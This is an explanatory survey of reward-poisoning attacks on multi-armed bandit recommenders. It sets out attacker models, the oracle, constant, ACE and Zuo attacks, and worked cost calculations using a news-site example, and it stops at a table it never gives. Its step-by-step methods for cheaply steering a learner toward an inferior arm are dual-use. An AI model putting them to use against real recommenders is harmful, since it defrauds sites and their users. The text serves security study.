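# Omniscient attackers and realistic attacks in bandit security: what worst-case analysis shows

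## How a bandit learner works and how its data can be altered

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm picks one of several options and receives a reward for it, without learning what reward the others would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the algorithm is like a player deciding which of several machines with unknown payouts to play next. Thompson, who first studied the problem in 1933, had clinical trials in mind. Most of the prominent uses today are on the web, where bandit algorithms choose advertisements and headlines, among many other things.

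A bandit algorithm learns only from rewards, so anyone who can alter or forge them can steer its choices. Researchers study how far an attacker can steer the algorithm and how to defend against it. Much of this work assumes an attacker with implausible powers, which people who sell fake reviews or clicks don't have. The most extreme case is the omniscient attacker, who knows the true quality of every option and sees every choice before acting.

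### A news site as a bandit problem

Suppose a news site has one slot at the top of its home page and a small pool of articles to fill it. The site shows each visitor one article, and the visitor either clicks or does not. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses this as a running example for the basic theory. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tests a personalised version on more than 33 million recorded events from the Yahoo! front page.

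The example is simplified but close to current practice. According to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), the newspaper frequently ranks home-page stories with a contextual bandit, a variant that also uses information about the reader, and editors can override the ranking by pinning a story to the top. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a bandit that picks thumbnails for short videos. It reports that the bandit increased by 1.72% the rate of "satisfied" clicks, a measure that also reflects watch time and likes.

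Each article is an arm, and showing it to a visitor is called pulling that arm. The bandit learner is the algorithm that chooses which arm to pull. A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, so an arm's mean reward is the article's click-through rate, which the site does not know. The horizon, T, is the total number of rounds, here the number of visitors. The basic theory assumes that mean rewards stay fixed and that each visitor's response is an independent random draw. This is a simplification for news, since readers lose interest in stories as they age.

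Let there be two articles, A with a mean reward of 0.30 and B with 0.10. (Real click rates are usually lower; these keep the arithmetic short.) The gap between them is 0.20. Regret is the reward the learner loses compared with always pulling the best arm:

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ\* is the best mean reward and μ(a_t) is the mean reward of the arm pulled in round t. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write the same quantity in a handier form: multiply each arm's gap by the number of times the learner pulls it, and add up. A learner that shows B to 5,000 visitors has a regret of 5,000 × 0.20 = 1,000 clicks. The sum uses true mean rewards. If somebody tampers with the recorded clicks, the regret is still there, but the site can no longer read it off its own records.

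### How regret grows

Some regret is unavoidable, because a learner has to show B repeatedly to find out that B is worse. Learners are therefore judged by how their regret grows with the horizon.

| Growth | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Share of rounds at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (log T) | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.0014% |
| Square-root (√T) | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Linear (T) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

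These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large but don't change how the loss grows with the number of visitors. Logarithmic and square-root growth are both sublinear, meaning that the loss per visitor tends to zero as the number of visitors increases. Under linear growth, it doesn't tend to zero. For example, a site that always shows B loses 200,000 clicks over a million visitors and 2,000,000 over ten million, which is 0.2 clicks per visitor in both cases.

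For any fixed set of arms, a learner that performs tolerably on every problem of this kind can do no better than logarithmic regret, a result that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi take from Lai and Robbins (1985). Telling two arms apart takes a number of pulls of order log T divided by the gap squared, and each pull of the worse arm adds the gap to the regret, so the total is of order log T divided by the gap. That expression grows without limit as the gap shrinks, but the actual regret does not, since confusing two nearly equal articles loses almost nothing. Regret is largest at intermediate gaps, which are just small enough to be hard to detect over the horizon. There it is of order √(KT), where K is the number of arms, and Slivkins proves that every learner has regret of at least that order on some problem. With two articles and a million visitors, √(KT) is about 1,400. A good learner thus has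 logarithmic regret at any given gap and roughly a square-root guarantee across all gaps at once.

### Three ways to choose

A learner that always shows the article with the best average so far can fail badly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that pay off with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the learner starts with the worst arm and it pays off on its first two pulls, its estimate ends up near 0.7. The estimates for the other two arms stay at their starting value of 0.5, so the learner never tries them. A learner therefore has to explore, which means pulling arms that currently look worse, and the three standard learners differ in how they do this.

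**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, gives each arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest one. The index in much of the attack literature is

empirical mean + 3σ√(log t / N),

where the empirical mean is the arm's average recorded reward, t is the current round, N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm so far, log is the natural logarithm and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is always large enough. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, obtained this index by fixing two parameters in a more general rule from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi. The added term is a bonus for uncertainty: it shrinks as an arm collects pulls and creeps upward while the arm waits.

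Suppose 10,000 visitors have come and gone. Article A has had 9,660 showings and an average of 0.30; article B has had 340 showings and an average of 0.10. For the next visitor log t is 9.21, so with σ = 1/2 the two indices are

- A: 0.30 + 1.5 × √(9.21 / 9,660) = 0.30 + 0.0463 = 0.3463
- B: 0.10 + 1.5 × √(9.21 / 340) = 0.10 + 0.2469 = 0.3469

The learner shows B, although B's average is a third of A's. If the visitor does not click, B's index drops to 0.3462 and the next visitor sees A again. B keeps getting occasional trials, at longer and longer intervals. The regret theorem in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi limits the lost clicks in this case to at most (9 / gap) × log T + 1.8, or about 624 for a million visitors.

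**Epsilon-greedy**, a cruder method, shows the article with the best average with probability 1 − ε and a random article with probability ε. If ε stays at 0.1, about 100,000 of a million visitors get a random article, half of those get B, and the site loses 10,000 clicks on exploration alone. This loss grows linearly with T, as *Online Learning* (2018) notes of any constant ε. If ε instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, regret grows only logarithmically, provided whoever sets the rate has a fair idea of the smallest gap. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that performance falls off quickly when the guess is poor.

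**Thompson sampling** dates from a 1933 paper by Thompson. For every article, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible click rates, which is wide when there is little data and narrow when there is a lot. For each visitor, it draws one click rate from each distribution, shows the article with the highest draw, and updates that article's distribution with the result. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that have had 600 successes in 1,000 trials, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. Thompson sampling pulls them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It all but ignores the arm that is almost certainly worse and explores the one with only five trials, whereas epsilon-greedy would explore both equally. Its regret is also logarithmic.

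When rewards are clicks, all three learners need to store only how often the site has shown each article and how many clicks it has received. Someone who can change the click counts can therefore influence any of them without access to the algorithm.

### The standard attack

Jun and colleagues set out the protocol that much of the later work on attacks has adopted. The attacker wants the learner to pull an inferior arm, called the target arm, which is B in the news site example. Each round runs as follows.

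1. The learner pulls an arm by its usual rule.
2. The world produces a genuine reward for that arm, in this case a click or no click.
3. The attacker sees both the arm and the reward, and changes the reward by any amount, or leaves it alone.
4. The learner receives only the changed value and updates its averages as if the value were genuine.

The attacker sits between the visitor and the learner. Jun and colleagues note that industrial bandits choose arms, collect rewards and update the algorithm in separate places, so an intruder might tamper with the data where the system matches a reward to its arm or where it sends the matched data on for the update. Parse.ly, which uses Thompson sampling to test headlines for publishers, also handles the data in several steps. According to its documentation, *How Headline Testing works* (Radke, 2025), a script in the visitor's browser swaps in one of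 the competing headlines, counts the first display as an impression and records the first click as a success. The totals of clicks and of impressions without clicks then determine which headline later visitors see.

In this protocol, the attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards, |α₁| + |α₂| + … + |α_T|, where α_t is the amount the attacker subtracts from the reward in round t. (For attackers who add fake records and leave genuine rewards alone, the cost is usually the number of fake records.) Lowering the average reward of an article shown N times by 0.20 requires a total change of 0.20 × N. For article A, that is 2 after ten showings and 1,932 after 9,660, so an attacker has good reason to start early.

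*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) states both conditions for a successful attack. The learner must pull the target arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds, T − o(T), and the attack cost must also be sublinear, o(T). Over a long enough horizon, nearly every visitor sees B while the average attack cost per visitor falls towards zero. This is as bad for the site as having no learner, because regret again grows linearly, to close to 200,000 clicks in a million rounds.

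The cost condition rules out the most obvious attack, which is to inflate B's clicks until B looks better than A. The attacker would have to add more than 0.20 on average every time the site showed B, and a successful attack makes the site show B almost always, so the total change would exceed 200,000 and grow in proportion to T. Removing clicks from A requires far less change, because the attacker alters the data only when the site shows A, and a good learner, meaning one with low regret, seldom shows an article that looks inferior.

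Jun and colleagues simulated attacks of this second kind on bandits with two arms. An epsilon-greedy learner pulled the target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. A UCB learner pulled the target arm in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 without it.

The attacker in those simulations did not know the true mean rewards and estimated them along the way. Jun and colleagues say that an attacker almost never knows them in practice. Their attacker still sees every pull, can act in every round and may change a reward by any amount. Zeng and colleagues consider these powers unrealistic because nobody can rewrite the ratings that thousands of real customers submit to a restaurant app, though many people can open fake accounts. A real site would also reject some alterations that the protocol permits. For example, an attacker who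 waited until A had been shown 9,660 times and then pulled its average down in one step would have to enter about minus 1,900 clicks for a single visitor, which even a simple validity check would reject.

The omniscient attacker is even less realistic, because it has all these powers and also knows every article's true click rate. Theorists have nonetheless based much of the subject on such attackers, which raises the question of what we can learn from an attacker nobody expects to meet.

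## What an omniscient attacker knows and can do

"Omniscient" describes what an attacker knows, but the attackers in the proofs can also do a great deal, and papers often use the word for both. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, treats an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability separately. In bandit attacks the goal is usually to make the learner pull the target arm, so attackers differ mainly in knowledge and capability. Capability, or reach, means which rewards the attacker can change, in which rounds and by how much.

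### Knowledge and reach

| Power | Kind | In the news site example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the true mean rewards | Knowledge | Visitors click A 30% of the time and B 10% |
| Knowing the algorithm | Knowledge | The site runs UCB with σ = 1/2 |
| Knowing the history | Knowledge | Every past showing and every recorded click |
| Knowing the horizon | Knowledge | The site will have a million visitors |
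| Seeing the pull before acting | Knowledge | This visitor is looking at A |
| Seeing the genuine reward before acting | Knowledge | This visitor clicked |
| Acting in every round | Reach | The attacker can edit any visitor's record |
| Changing a reward by any amount | Reach | The attacker can enter minus 1,900 clicks for one visitor |
| Going unnoticed | Reach | The site never checks its records |

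An omniscient attacker knows everything in the table, although definitions often leave out the horizon T, which is useful to know. The attack that Jun and colleagues designed against UCB keeps every other arm's average reward some margin below the target arm's. A wider margin requires larger changes, but on fewer pulls. An attacker who knows T can choose the margin to suit it, and the total change to rewards then grows with √(log T) instead of log T. For a million visitors, that is 3.7 instead of 13.8, before constant factors.

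Whether an attack goes unnoticed depends at least as much on whether the site checks its records as on the attacker. The attacker in Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) keeps the total change it makes to the rewards small to avoid detection, but a small total is a poor guide to what a site would notice. The entry of minus 1,900 clicks, which a simple check would reject, averages only about 0.002 clicks per visitor over a million visitors.

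What an attacker knows and what it can do vary independently. Liu and Shroff's attacker knows neither the mean rewards nor the algorithm, yet it watches every pull and can change any reward by any amount. The attacker in Ma and Zhou's *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) knows only how fast the learner's regret grows. It also watches every pull, but it must keep the values it alters between 0 and 1. By contrast, the attacker in *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) knows the learner's policy, its stored data, the final round and the range of valid rewards, but it can only add fake records before the learner goes into service.

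In the standard protocol, even an attacker with every power in the table can alter only the reward of the arm the learner has just pulled. Zeng and colleagues point out that a fake user can review any restaurant, whichever one the app recommended. The standard attacker is unrealistically strong in most respects, but it lacks this ability, so a proof about it doesn't automatically cover attackers with fewer of the powers in the table.

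### The order of moves

Of all these powers, seeing the pull before acting has the most influence on how researchers classify attackers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, take three types from the theory of online learning:

- An oblivious attacker settles all its alterations before the first round.
- A medium attacker decides round by round and can use everything that has happened so far, but it must fix its alterations for all arms before the learner pulls one.
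- A strong attacker waits for the pull, sees the arm and its reward, and then decides.

The names are not uniform. Wang and colleagues also call the oblivious attacker "weak", while other papers use "weak" for the medium one.

The medium attacker comes from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which gave the corruption model its name. In each round, the learner sets a probability of pulling each arm, the environment draws a reward for every arm, and the attacker alters any of these rewards. The learner then draws its arm, so the attacker knows the probabilities but not which arm will be drawn. Recent work keeps this rule. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the attacker knows the learner's policy and current probabilities but not its random numbers. In *Mixing Makes Markovian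 Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), the attacker knows the policy and the history but not the current choice.

The medium attacker sees more than the strong one in one respect. It sees the reward each arm would have given in the current round, while the strong attacker in Wang and colleagues' protocol sees only the reward of the arm pulled.

### Why the order matters when the learner randomises

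Suppose the news site uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, and an attacker has already lowered article A's recorded average below B's. The site now shows B with probability 0.95 and A with probability 0.05. The attacker wants to keep A's average below B's by erasing every click on A. Over the next 10,000 visitors the site shows A about 500 times, and about 150 of those visitors click.

A strong attacker waits for those 150 clicks and erases them. A medium attacker has to act before it knows who will see A. In the model, every visitor has a response to each article fixed in advance, and about 3,000 of the 10,000 visitors would click A if they saw it. The medium attacker has to erase all 3,000 of these clicks, and about 2,850 of the alterations are wasted on visitors who see B. It makes 20 times as many alterations as the strong attacker for the same effect, and 20 is 1 divided by the probability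 of showing A.

The difference depends on how the two models measure attack cost. In each round, Wang and colleagues count a medium attacker's largest alteration to any arm, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. For a strong attacker, they count only the alteration to the arm pulled. If they measured a medium attacker's cost the same way, its disadvantage would disappear. It could specify for each arm the change that a strong attacker would make if the learner pulled it, and the learner would receive the same rewards.

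Ma and Zhou's attack shows that an attack's measured size depends heavily on which alterations are counted. Before play begins, they fix a rule for altering every arm that ignores how the learner behaves. The total is still sublinear because they count only changes to the arm the learner pulls. Counting unused alterations makes sense when an attacker has to spend effort in advance, for instance by paying readers not to click A before anyone knows which of them will see it.

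Under the usual accounting, randomising protects a learner against medium attackers. Lykouris and colleagues use this in a defence that runs several copies of a learner in parallel and randomly chooses which copy decides in each round. A copy chosen with probability p receives, on average, only a fraction p of the alterations.

Randomising can make a learner more vulnerable to a strong attacker. Many randomised learners correct for rare pulls by dividing each reward by the probability of the pull. If that probability is 0.05, altering the reward by one unit moves the learner's estimate by 20 units. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, describe how a strong attacker exploits this by doing nothing in most rounds and using its budget when the learner pulls an arm it rarely chooses.

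### Why it makes no difference when the learner is deterministic

UCB is deterministic, so an attacker with the algorithm and the records can work out which arm it will choose before the next visitor arrives. In the earlier example, A's index was 0.3463 and B's was 0.3469 after 10,000 visitors, so the next visitor sees B. The attacker leaves A's reward alone in that round and waits for one in which A's index is the highest. A medium attacker who does this makes the same alterations as a strong one and wastes none. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy write in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2021) that there is "no relevant distinction" between the two types when the learner is deterministic.

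An attacker can predict UCB's next pull without observing it if it knows the algorithm and its settings, the rule for breaking ties, and the learner's records, including the attacker's own alterations. An attacker who lacks any of these may mispredict the pull, so observing it becomes valuable. If the learner randomises, knowledge can't replace observation, because even perfect knowledge of the algorithm gives only the probability of each pull.

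### Attackers and adversarial environments

Bandit theory had an adversary before anyone studied attacks. In an adversarial bandit problem, the arms have no fixed mean rewards, and an adversary may choose each round's rewards to make the learner do badly. Ma and Zhou call this the environmental adversary. Their attacker is a separate party who sits between the environment and the learner.

An environmental adversary changes the rewards the site actually receives. If readers tire of article A, the site loses clicks, and that loss counts toward regret. When an attacker falsifies the record to show no click after a reader has clicked, regret is still calculated from the actual click.

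This is why designing a learner for adversarial problems doesn't make it resistant to attacks. Exp3, the classic learner of this kind, has sublinear regret whatever rewards the environment produces. But Ma and Zhou observe that under an attack like theirs, the learner behaves exactly as if the altered rewards were the environment, so the guarantee applies to the altered rewards. If an attacker erases every click on A, the learner receives nothing from A and 0.10 per showing from B. A learner that keeps its guarantee will then show B to nearly everyone, as the attacker wants, and a better learner will do so more reliably. Over a million visitors, its regret is small when measured against the altered rewards but close to 200,000 clicks when measured against the true ones.

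Papers on the corruption model differ over which rewards to count when defining regret. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use the true means. Wang and colleagues note that switching between altered and genuine rewards changes the regret by at most twice the total alteration, so the choice hardly matters when that total is small. In the example just given, the total is large, about 300,000, because the corruption model counts A's clicks for all visitors, including those who never saw A.

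The two adversaries can also have different goals. Ma and Zhou give an example with two arms and losses instead of rewards. Over a horizon T of a million rounds, one arm loses 0.999 in every round and the other loses 1. A learner that always picks the worse arm has a regret of 1,000, which is √T and within Exp3's regret bound. A seller who wanted that arm promoted would succeed completely, and the learner's guarantee would still hold. This can't happen when mean rewards are fixed, as on the news site, because pulling an inferior arm in nearly every round produces a regret of nearly T times the gap in mean reward.

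Di and Gu put both adversaries into one model. They study linear bandits, in which known features describe each arm and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. In each round an adversary sets the true weights, the learner pulls an arm, and the adversary then falsifies the reward. They give two reasons why the falsification can't count as part of the environment. First, it depends on which arm the learner pulled, so no weights chosen beforehand could reproduce it. Second, regret is still measured by the true rewards. Only the second reason applies to an attack like Ma and Zhou's on a bandit without features.

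### Borderline cases

The attacker that Xu and colleagues analyse knows the mean rewards, the horizon and the algorithm, but it never sees a pull, so it is not omniscient. It is oblivious, because it can work out before the first round which rewards to alter and for how long. (If it doesn't know the means, it estimates them from early rewards, which makes it a medium attacker.) It still succeeds against UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, provided the target arm's mean reward is not too small. While the attack lasts, it sets the rewards of all arms, so it could predict UCB's pulls during that time without seeing them.

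An omniscient attacker may still be harmless if it can make only small changes. Suppose an article's reward is the share of it that a visitor reads, with the same means of 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, and the attacker can change each reward by at most 0.15. Lowering A's rewards by that much leaves A at 0.15, still ahead of B. Jun and colleagues prove that, in general, subtracting a constant amount from every arm except the target succeeds only if the amount exceeds the largest gap. The attacker could also raise B's rewards by slightly more than 0.05 each time B is shown, but the total change would grow in proportion to T. With a limit below 0.10, no combination works, because A's average stays above B's in the long run.

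Foreknowledge is harder to place. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, study a learner that wants to find the arm with the highest median reward from as few samples as possible. Each sample has a probability ε of contamination, which means that the attacker can replace it with any value at all. They compare three attackers:

- The oblivious attacker chooses its false values without seeing the genuine ones.
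- The prescient attacker knows all the genuine rewards, past and future, and which samples will be contaminated.
- The malicious attacker knows this too, and can also make contamination more likely for some reward values than for others, as long as its overall probability stays at ε.

In this setting, the prescient attacker is no more dangerous than the oblivious one. If 100 of 1,000 samples from one arm are contaminated, the most either attacker can do to raise the median is to replace all 100 with very high values, which requires no foresight. The median is then the 500th-lowest of the 900 genuine values, at about the 56th percentile of the true distribution. The malicious attacker can do better because it chooses which samples to contaminate. By replacing 100 samples that would have been low with very high values, it moves the median to about the 60th percentile.

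The result depends on contamination affecting a fixed share of samples. In the attacks on bandit learners, the attacker chooses which rounds to corrupt and tries to keep the total change small, so foresight could help it change less. An attacker who knew that the next 50 visitors to see A would not click could leave A's rewards unchanged for a while.

Foreseeing the learner's random draws would help an attacker much more than foreseeing rewards. Altschuler and colleagues' prescient attacker foresees rewards, and in the corruption model the attacker is explicitly not given the learner's random numbers. A medium attacker who had those numbers would know every pull in advance, so a learner that randomised would be as predictable as UCB.

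## The oracle attack and attackers who lack its knowledge

In the oracle attack, an attacker who knows every arm's true mean reward can steer any low-regret learner toward a target arm by subtracting a fixed amount from each other arm's rewards. Jun and colleagues call this attack impractical but use it as a benchmark. If an attacker who doesn't know these means does nearly as well, a site gains little protection from keeping its click rates secret.

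### How the oracle attack works

Let an arm's gap, Δ, be its mean reward minus the target arm's. The attacker chooses a small margin ε, unrelated to the exploration rate in epsilon-greedy. When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts Δ + ε from the reward, so the arm's mean drops to ε below the target's. The attacker never changes rewards from the target arm or from arms whose means are already at least ε below the target's.

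The proof that this works is short.

1. Subtracting a constant from independent random draws gives independent random draws with a lower mean and the same noise. The learner therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem, in which the target is the best arm and every other arm is at least ε worse.
2. The learner's regret guarantee applies to this altered problem. Each pull of a non-target arm adds at least ε to the regret there, so a learner whose regret is at most R(T) pulls non-target arms at most R(T) / ε times.
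3. The learner pulls the target in all the other rounds. The attacker pays only for non-target pulls, so the total change to rewards is at most R(T) / ε times the largest amount it subtracts.

If R(T) is sublinear, both conditions for a successful attack hold. Jun and colleagues write out the proof for learners with logarithmic regret, where the attack cost is also logarithmic. With a square-root regret guarantee, the bound on the cost grows like √T, which is still sublinear. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the site runs, only that its regret is sublinear. A learner with lower regret moves away from the better arms sooner, which lowers the attack cost.

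### A worked example

Suppose a site has three articles, X, Y and Z, and the reward for showing an article is the share of it that the visitor reads. The mean rewards are 0.9 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.5 for Z, the target. Rewards vary little between visitors (σ = 0.1). The learner is UCB with the index given earlier, the margin is 0.1, and the site gets a million visitors.

The attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward for X and 0.2 from every reward for Y, so both appear to have a mean of 0.4. UCB pulls X whenever its index is the highest. By the end, UCB has pulled Z nearly a million times, so Z's bonus is about 0.001 and its index is close to 0.5. After N pulls, X's index is about 0.4 + 0.3 × √(13.8 / N), which falls to 0.5 when N is 9 × 13.8, or about 124. The calculation for Y is the same.

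| Article | True mean | Amount subtracted | Apparent mean | Pulls | Total change to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 124 | 62 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 124 | 25 |
| Z (target) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 999,751 | 0 |

The attacker changes rewards by a total of about 87 units. The site loses about 400,000 units, because it shows nearly everyone an article whose mean reward is 0.4 below that of the best article. Without the attack, the same calculation gives Z about 8 pulls in a million.

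With ten times as many visitors, or ten million, log T rises from 13.8 to 16.1 and X and Y get about 145 pulls each. The cost rises by only 17%, to about 101.

These figures are approximate because they ignore Z's own bonus, which would lower each count by two or three pulls, and treat the averages as free of noise. After 124 pulls an average is typically off by about 0.009, enough to move the count by around 20 in either direction. The assumed noise level matters much more. For clicks, where σ = 1/2 is the safe setting, the pulls and the cost are 25 times as large, at about 3,100 pulls for each of X and Y and a cost of about 2,200.

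### Guessing the gaps

An attacker who doesn't know the means could subtract the same amount, A, from every non-target arm. Jun and colleagues call this the heuristic constant attack. A must exceed the largest gap, which is 0.4 here. If the attacker guesses too low and chooses A = 0.3, X still appears to have a mean of 0.6, ahead of Z. The learner settles on X, and the attacker subtracts 0.3 in nearly every round, about 300,000 in all, without getting Z promoted.

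A guess that is barely high enough also forces the attacker to make a large total change to the rewards. With A = 0.41, X appears only 0.01 worse than Z, so UCB pulls X about 10,000 times and the changes add up to about 4,100.

Jun and colleagues tried the constant attack on epsilon-greedy and UCB learners over 10,000 rounds, with two arms whose means were 1 and 0. Subtracting 1.2 from the better arm's rewards made the learners pull the target arm almost always, but 0.8 is too little because it leaves the better arm 0.2 ahead. Liu and Shroff allow a separate guess for each arm and prove that every guess must exceed that arm's gap.

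Jun and colleagues also object that a single constant subtracts more total reward than necessary from arms with small gaps. Whether it does depends on the learner. Epsilon-greedy explores Y equally often however bad Y looks, so subtracting 0.5 when 0.2 would be enough wastes 0.3 each time. UCB pulls an arm less often the worse it looks, so subtracting 0.5 from Y instead of 0.2 cuts its pulls from 124 to about 8, and the total subtracted from 25 to 4.

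### Replacing the means with estimates

The attacker that Jun and colleagues designed sees every genuine reward and knows what the learner has recorded, so it can calculate what the pulled arm's recorded average will become. It then subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that average below the target's. It doesn't need to know the gap. Its one difficulty is that the target's average, which comes from genuine rewards, may be too high by chance and fall later.

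A confidence margin deals with this:

β(N) = σ × √((2 / N) × log(π²KN² / 3δ)),

where N is the number of times the learner has pulled an arm, K is the number of arms and δ is the risk of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's genuine average stays within β(N) of its true mean in every round. The target's average might now be β(N) too high and later nearly as much too low, so the attacker keeps every other arm's average at least 2β(N) below it, N being the target's pull count.

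With δ = 0.05, β for article Z is 0.33 after one pull, 0.05 after 100 and 0.007 after 10,000. The attack shrinks this uncertainty quickly because it makes the learner pull Z in nearly every round.

Against epsilon-greedy, a lead of 2β is enough. The learner picks the target whenever it picks the arm with the best average, and it pulls other arms only when it explores at random. If the exploration rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the learner makes about log T of those pulls, so the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards is also logarithmic.

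UCB needs an extra margin, because its bonus would otherwise keep bringing the suppressed arms back. Jun and colleagues add a fixed amount Δ₀ to the lead and prove that UCB then pulls each non-target arm at most

2 + (9σ² / Δ₀²) × log T

times. With Δ₀ = 0.1, this is 126 pulls each for X and Y over a million visitors, compared with 124 under the oracle attack. Their theorem limits the cost to about 138, with 95% probability, where the oracle attack costs about 87. The limit is higher because it allows for the worst errors in the averages that the confidence margin permits.

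The UCB simulations described earlier, in which the learner pulled the target in all but 2 of ten million rounds, had two arms with normally distributed rewards. Jun and colleagues ran 100 trials, varying Δ₀ in one group and σ in the other. The attacker changed the rewards less in total as Δ₀ rose. Most of the change came near the beginning, when the attacker lowered the better arm's average so much that the target had the highest index for a long time.

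The epsilon-greedy simulations ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each, with an exploration rate of 1/t. The attack cost grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap was larger. Noisier rewards also raised the cost, but this effect shrank in later rounds.

### Attacking an unknown algorithm

Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB requires the attacker to know that the learner uses UCB. Liu and Shroff also drop this assumption. Their attacker estimates each arm's gap from the genuine rewards it has seen, adds the confidence margins of both averages, and subtracts the total from the reward every time the learner pulls that arm. They call this method "adaptive attack by constant estimation" (ACE). With high probability, the estimate is always above the true gap, so the attacker avoids subtracting too little, which is the mistake that makes the constant attack fail.

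For article X, whose gap is 0.4, ACE subtracts about 1.05 at first, since both margins are 0.33. After 100 pulls of X and many more of Z, it subtracts about 0.45. Liu and Shroff state that ACE subtracts a total of order log T against any learner with logarithmic regret.

The proof for ACE relies on the argument for the oracle attack, in which the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from each arm's rewards. ACE subtracts an amount that changes over time and exceeds the true gap by a margin that shrinks towards zero. A guarantee of logarithmic regret at each fixed gap doesn't cover a shrinking margin, so the log T claim for ACE is less secure than the one for the oracle attack.

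The simulations do support the claim that ACE works. Over 100,000 rounds with two arms, ACE made the learner's pulls of the target arm grow linearly with time. It changed the rewards slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy, and much more than their attack on UCB. A likely reason for the difference is that ACE's excess shrinks as an arm collects pulls, while Jun and colleagues keep a fixed extra margin against UCB. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can therefore still succeed, but may have to change the rewards much more.

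### Why the oracle attack is not the cheapest

The oracle attack uses the true means, but its definition doesn't specify the size of the margin. Against UCB, a small margin reduces the corruption per pull but increases the total, because the attacker has to corrupt many more pulls.

Suppose the attacker wants UCB to pull an arm only N times in T rounds. The arm's bonus after N pulls grows to 3σ√(log T / N) by the end, so the attacker has to lower the arm's average by its gap plus that bonus. Multiplying by N gives the total change:

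N × Δ + 3σ × √(N × log T).

Both terms grow with N, so the attacker keeps the total smallest by letting the learner pull each non-target arm once and heavily altering that one reward. The table shows this plan for X and Y together, with a million visitors.

| Margin below the target | Pulls of each non-target article | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 124 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
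| 1.115 | 1 | 2.7 |

The attackers in the first and last rows know the same means, but the attack cost in the last row is about a thirtieth of that in the first. The attacker in the last row also uses the facts that the learner is UCB and that a million visitors will come, which together determine the best margin. With ten million visitors, the lowest attack cost rises from 2.7 to 2.9. Jun and colleagues show in their supplement that, with the best margin, the oracle attack's cost grows with √(log T), as does the cost of their own attack on UCB.

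This plan works almost as well for an attacker who doesn't know the arms' means. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes a version for a known horizon, assuming for convenience that the learner pulls the target first. The attacker takes the target's first reward as a rough estimate of its mean. When the learner first pulls each other arm, the attacker lowers the reward until it is below that estimate by 3σ√(log T) plus an allowance for error. With an allowance of 3σ, or 0.3, the attacker changes rewards by a total of about 3.3 in the example. This is 0.6 more than the total for an attacker who knows the means and uses them optimally, and far less than for one who knows them and uses a margin of 0.1.

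### When the horizon is unknown

A site rarely knows T, the number of visitors it will have, and an outsider is even less likely to know it. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could also beat the fixed-margin oracle attack. They also didn't prove a lower bound on how much any attacker must alter the rewards. Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020, final version 2024) settles both questions for UCB.

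Zuo's attacker makes the margin grow with each pull. When the learner has pulled a non-target arm N times, the attacker lowers its average to 2β + 3σ × eᴺ below the target's, where β again depends on the target's pull count. In the example, the second term is 0.8 after one pull, 2.2 after two and 6.0 after three. UCB's bonus for any arm is at most 3σ√(log T), which is 1.1 for a million visitors, so the second term alone exceeds it after two pulls. In general, the number of pulls needed is at most half of log(log T), rounded up, which is 2 for a million visitors and stays 2 until T reaches about 5 × 10²³.

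Because the margin grows by a constant factor, it ends up only a few times larger than necessary. The total cost is of order √(log T), up to factors of order log(log T). The attacker doesn't need to know the mean rewards or the horizon. Zuo gives a similar attack on Thompson sampling.

Zuo compared these attacks with those of Jun and colleagues in simulations with two arms and a million rounds. The table gives the average total change to rewards.

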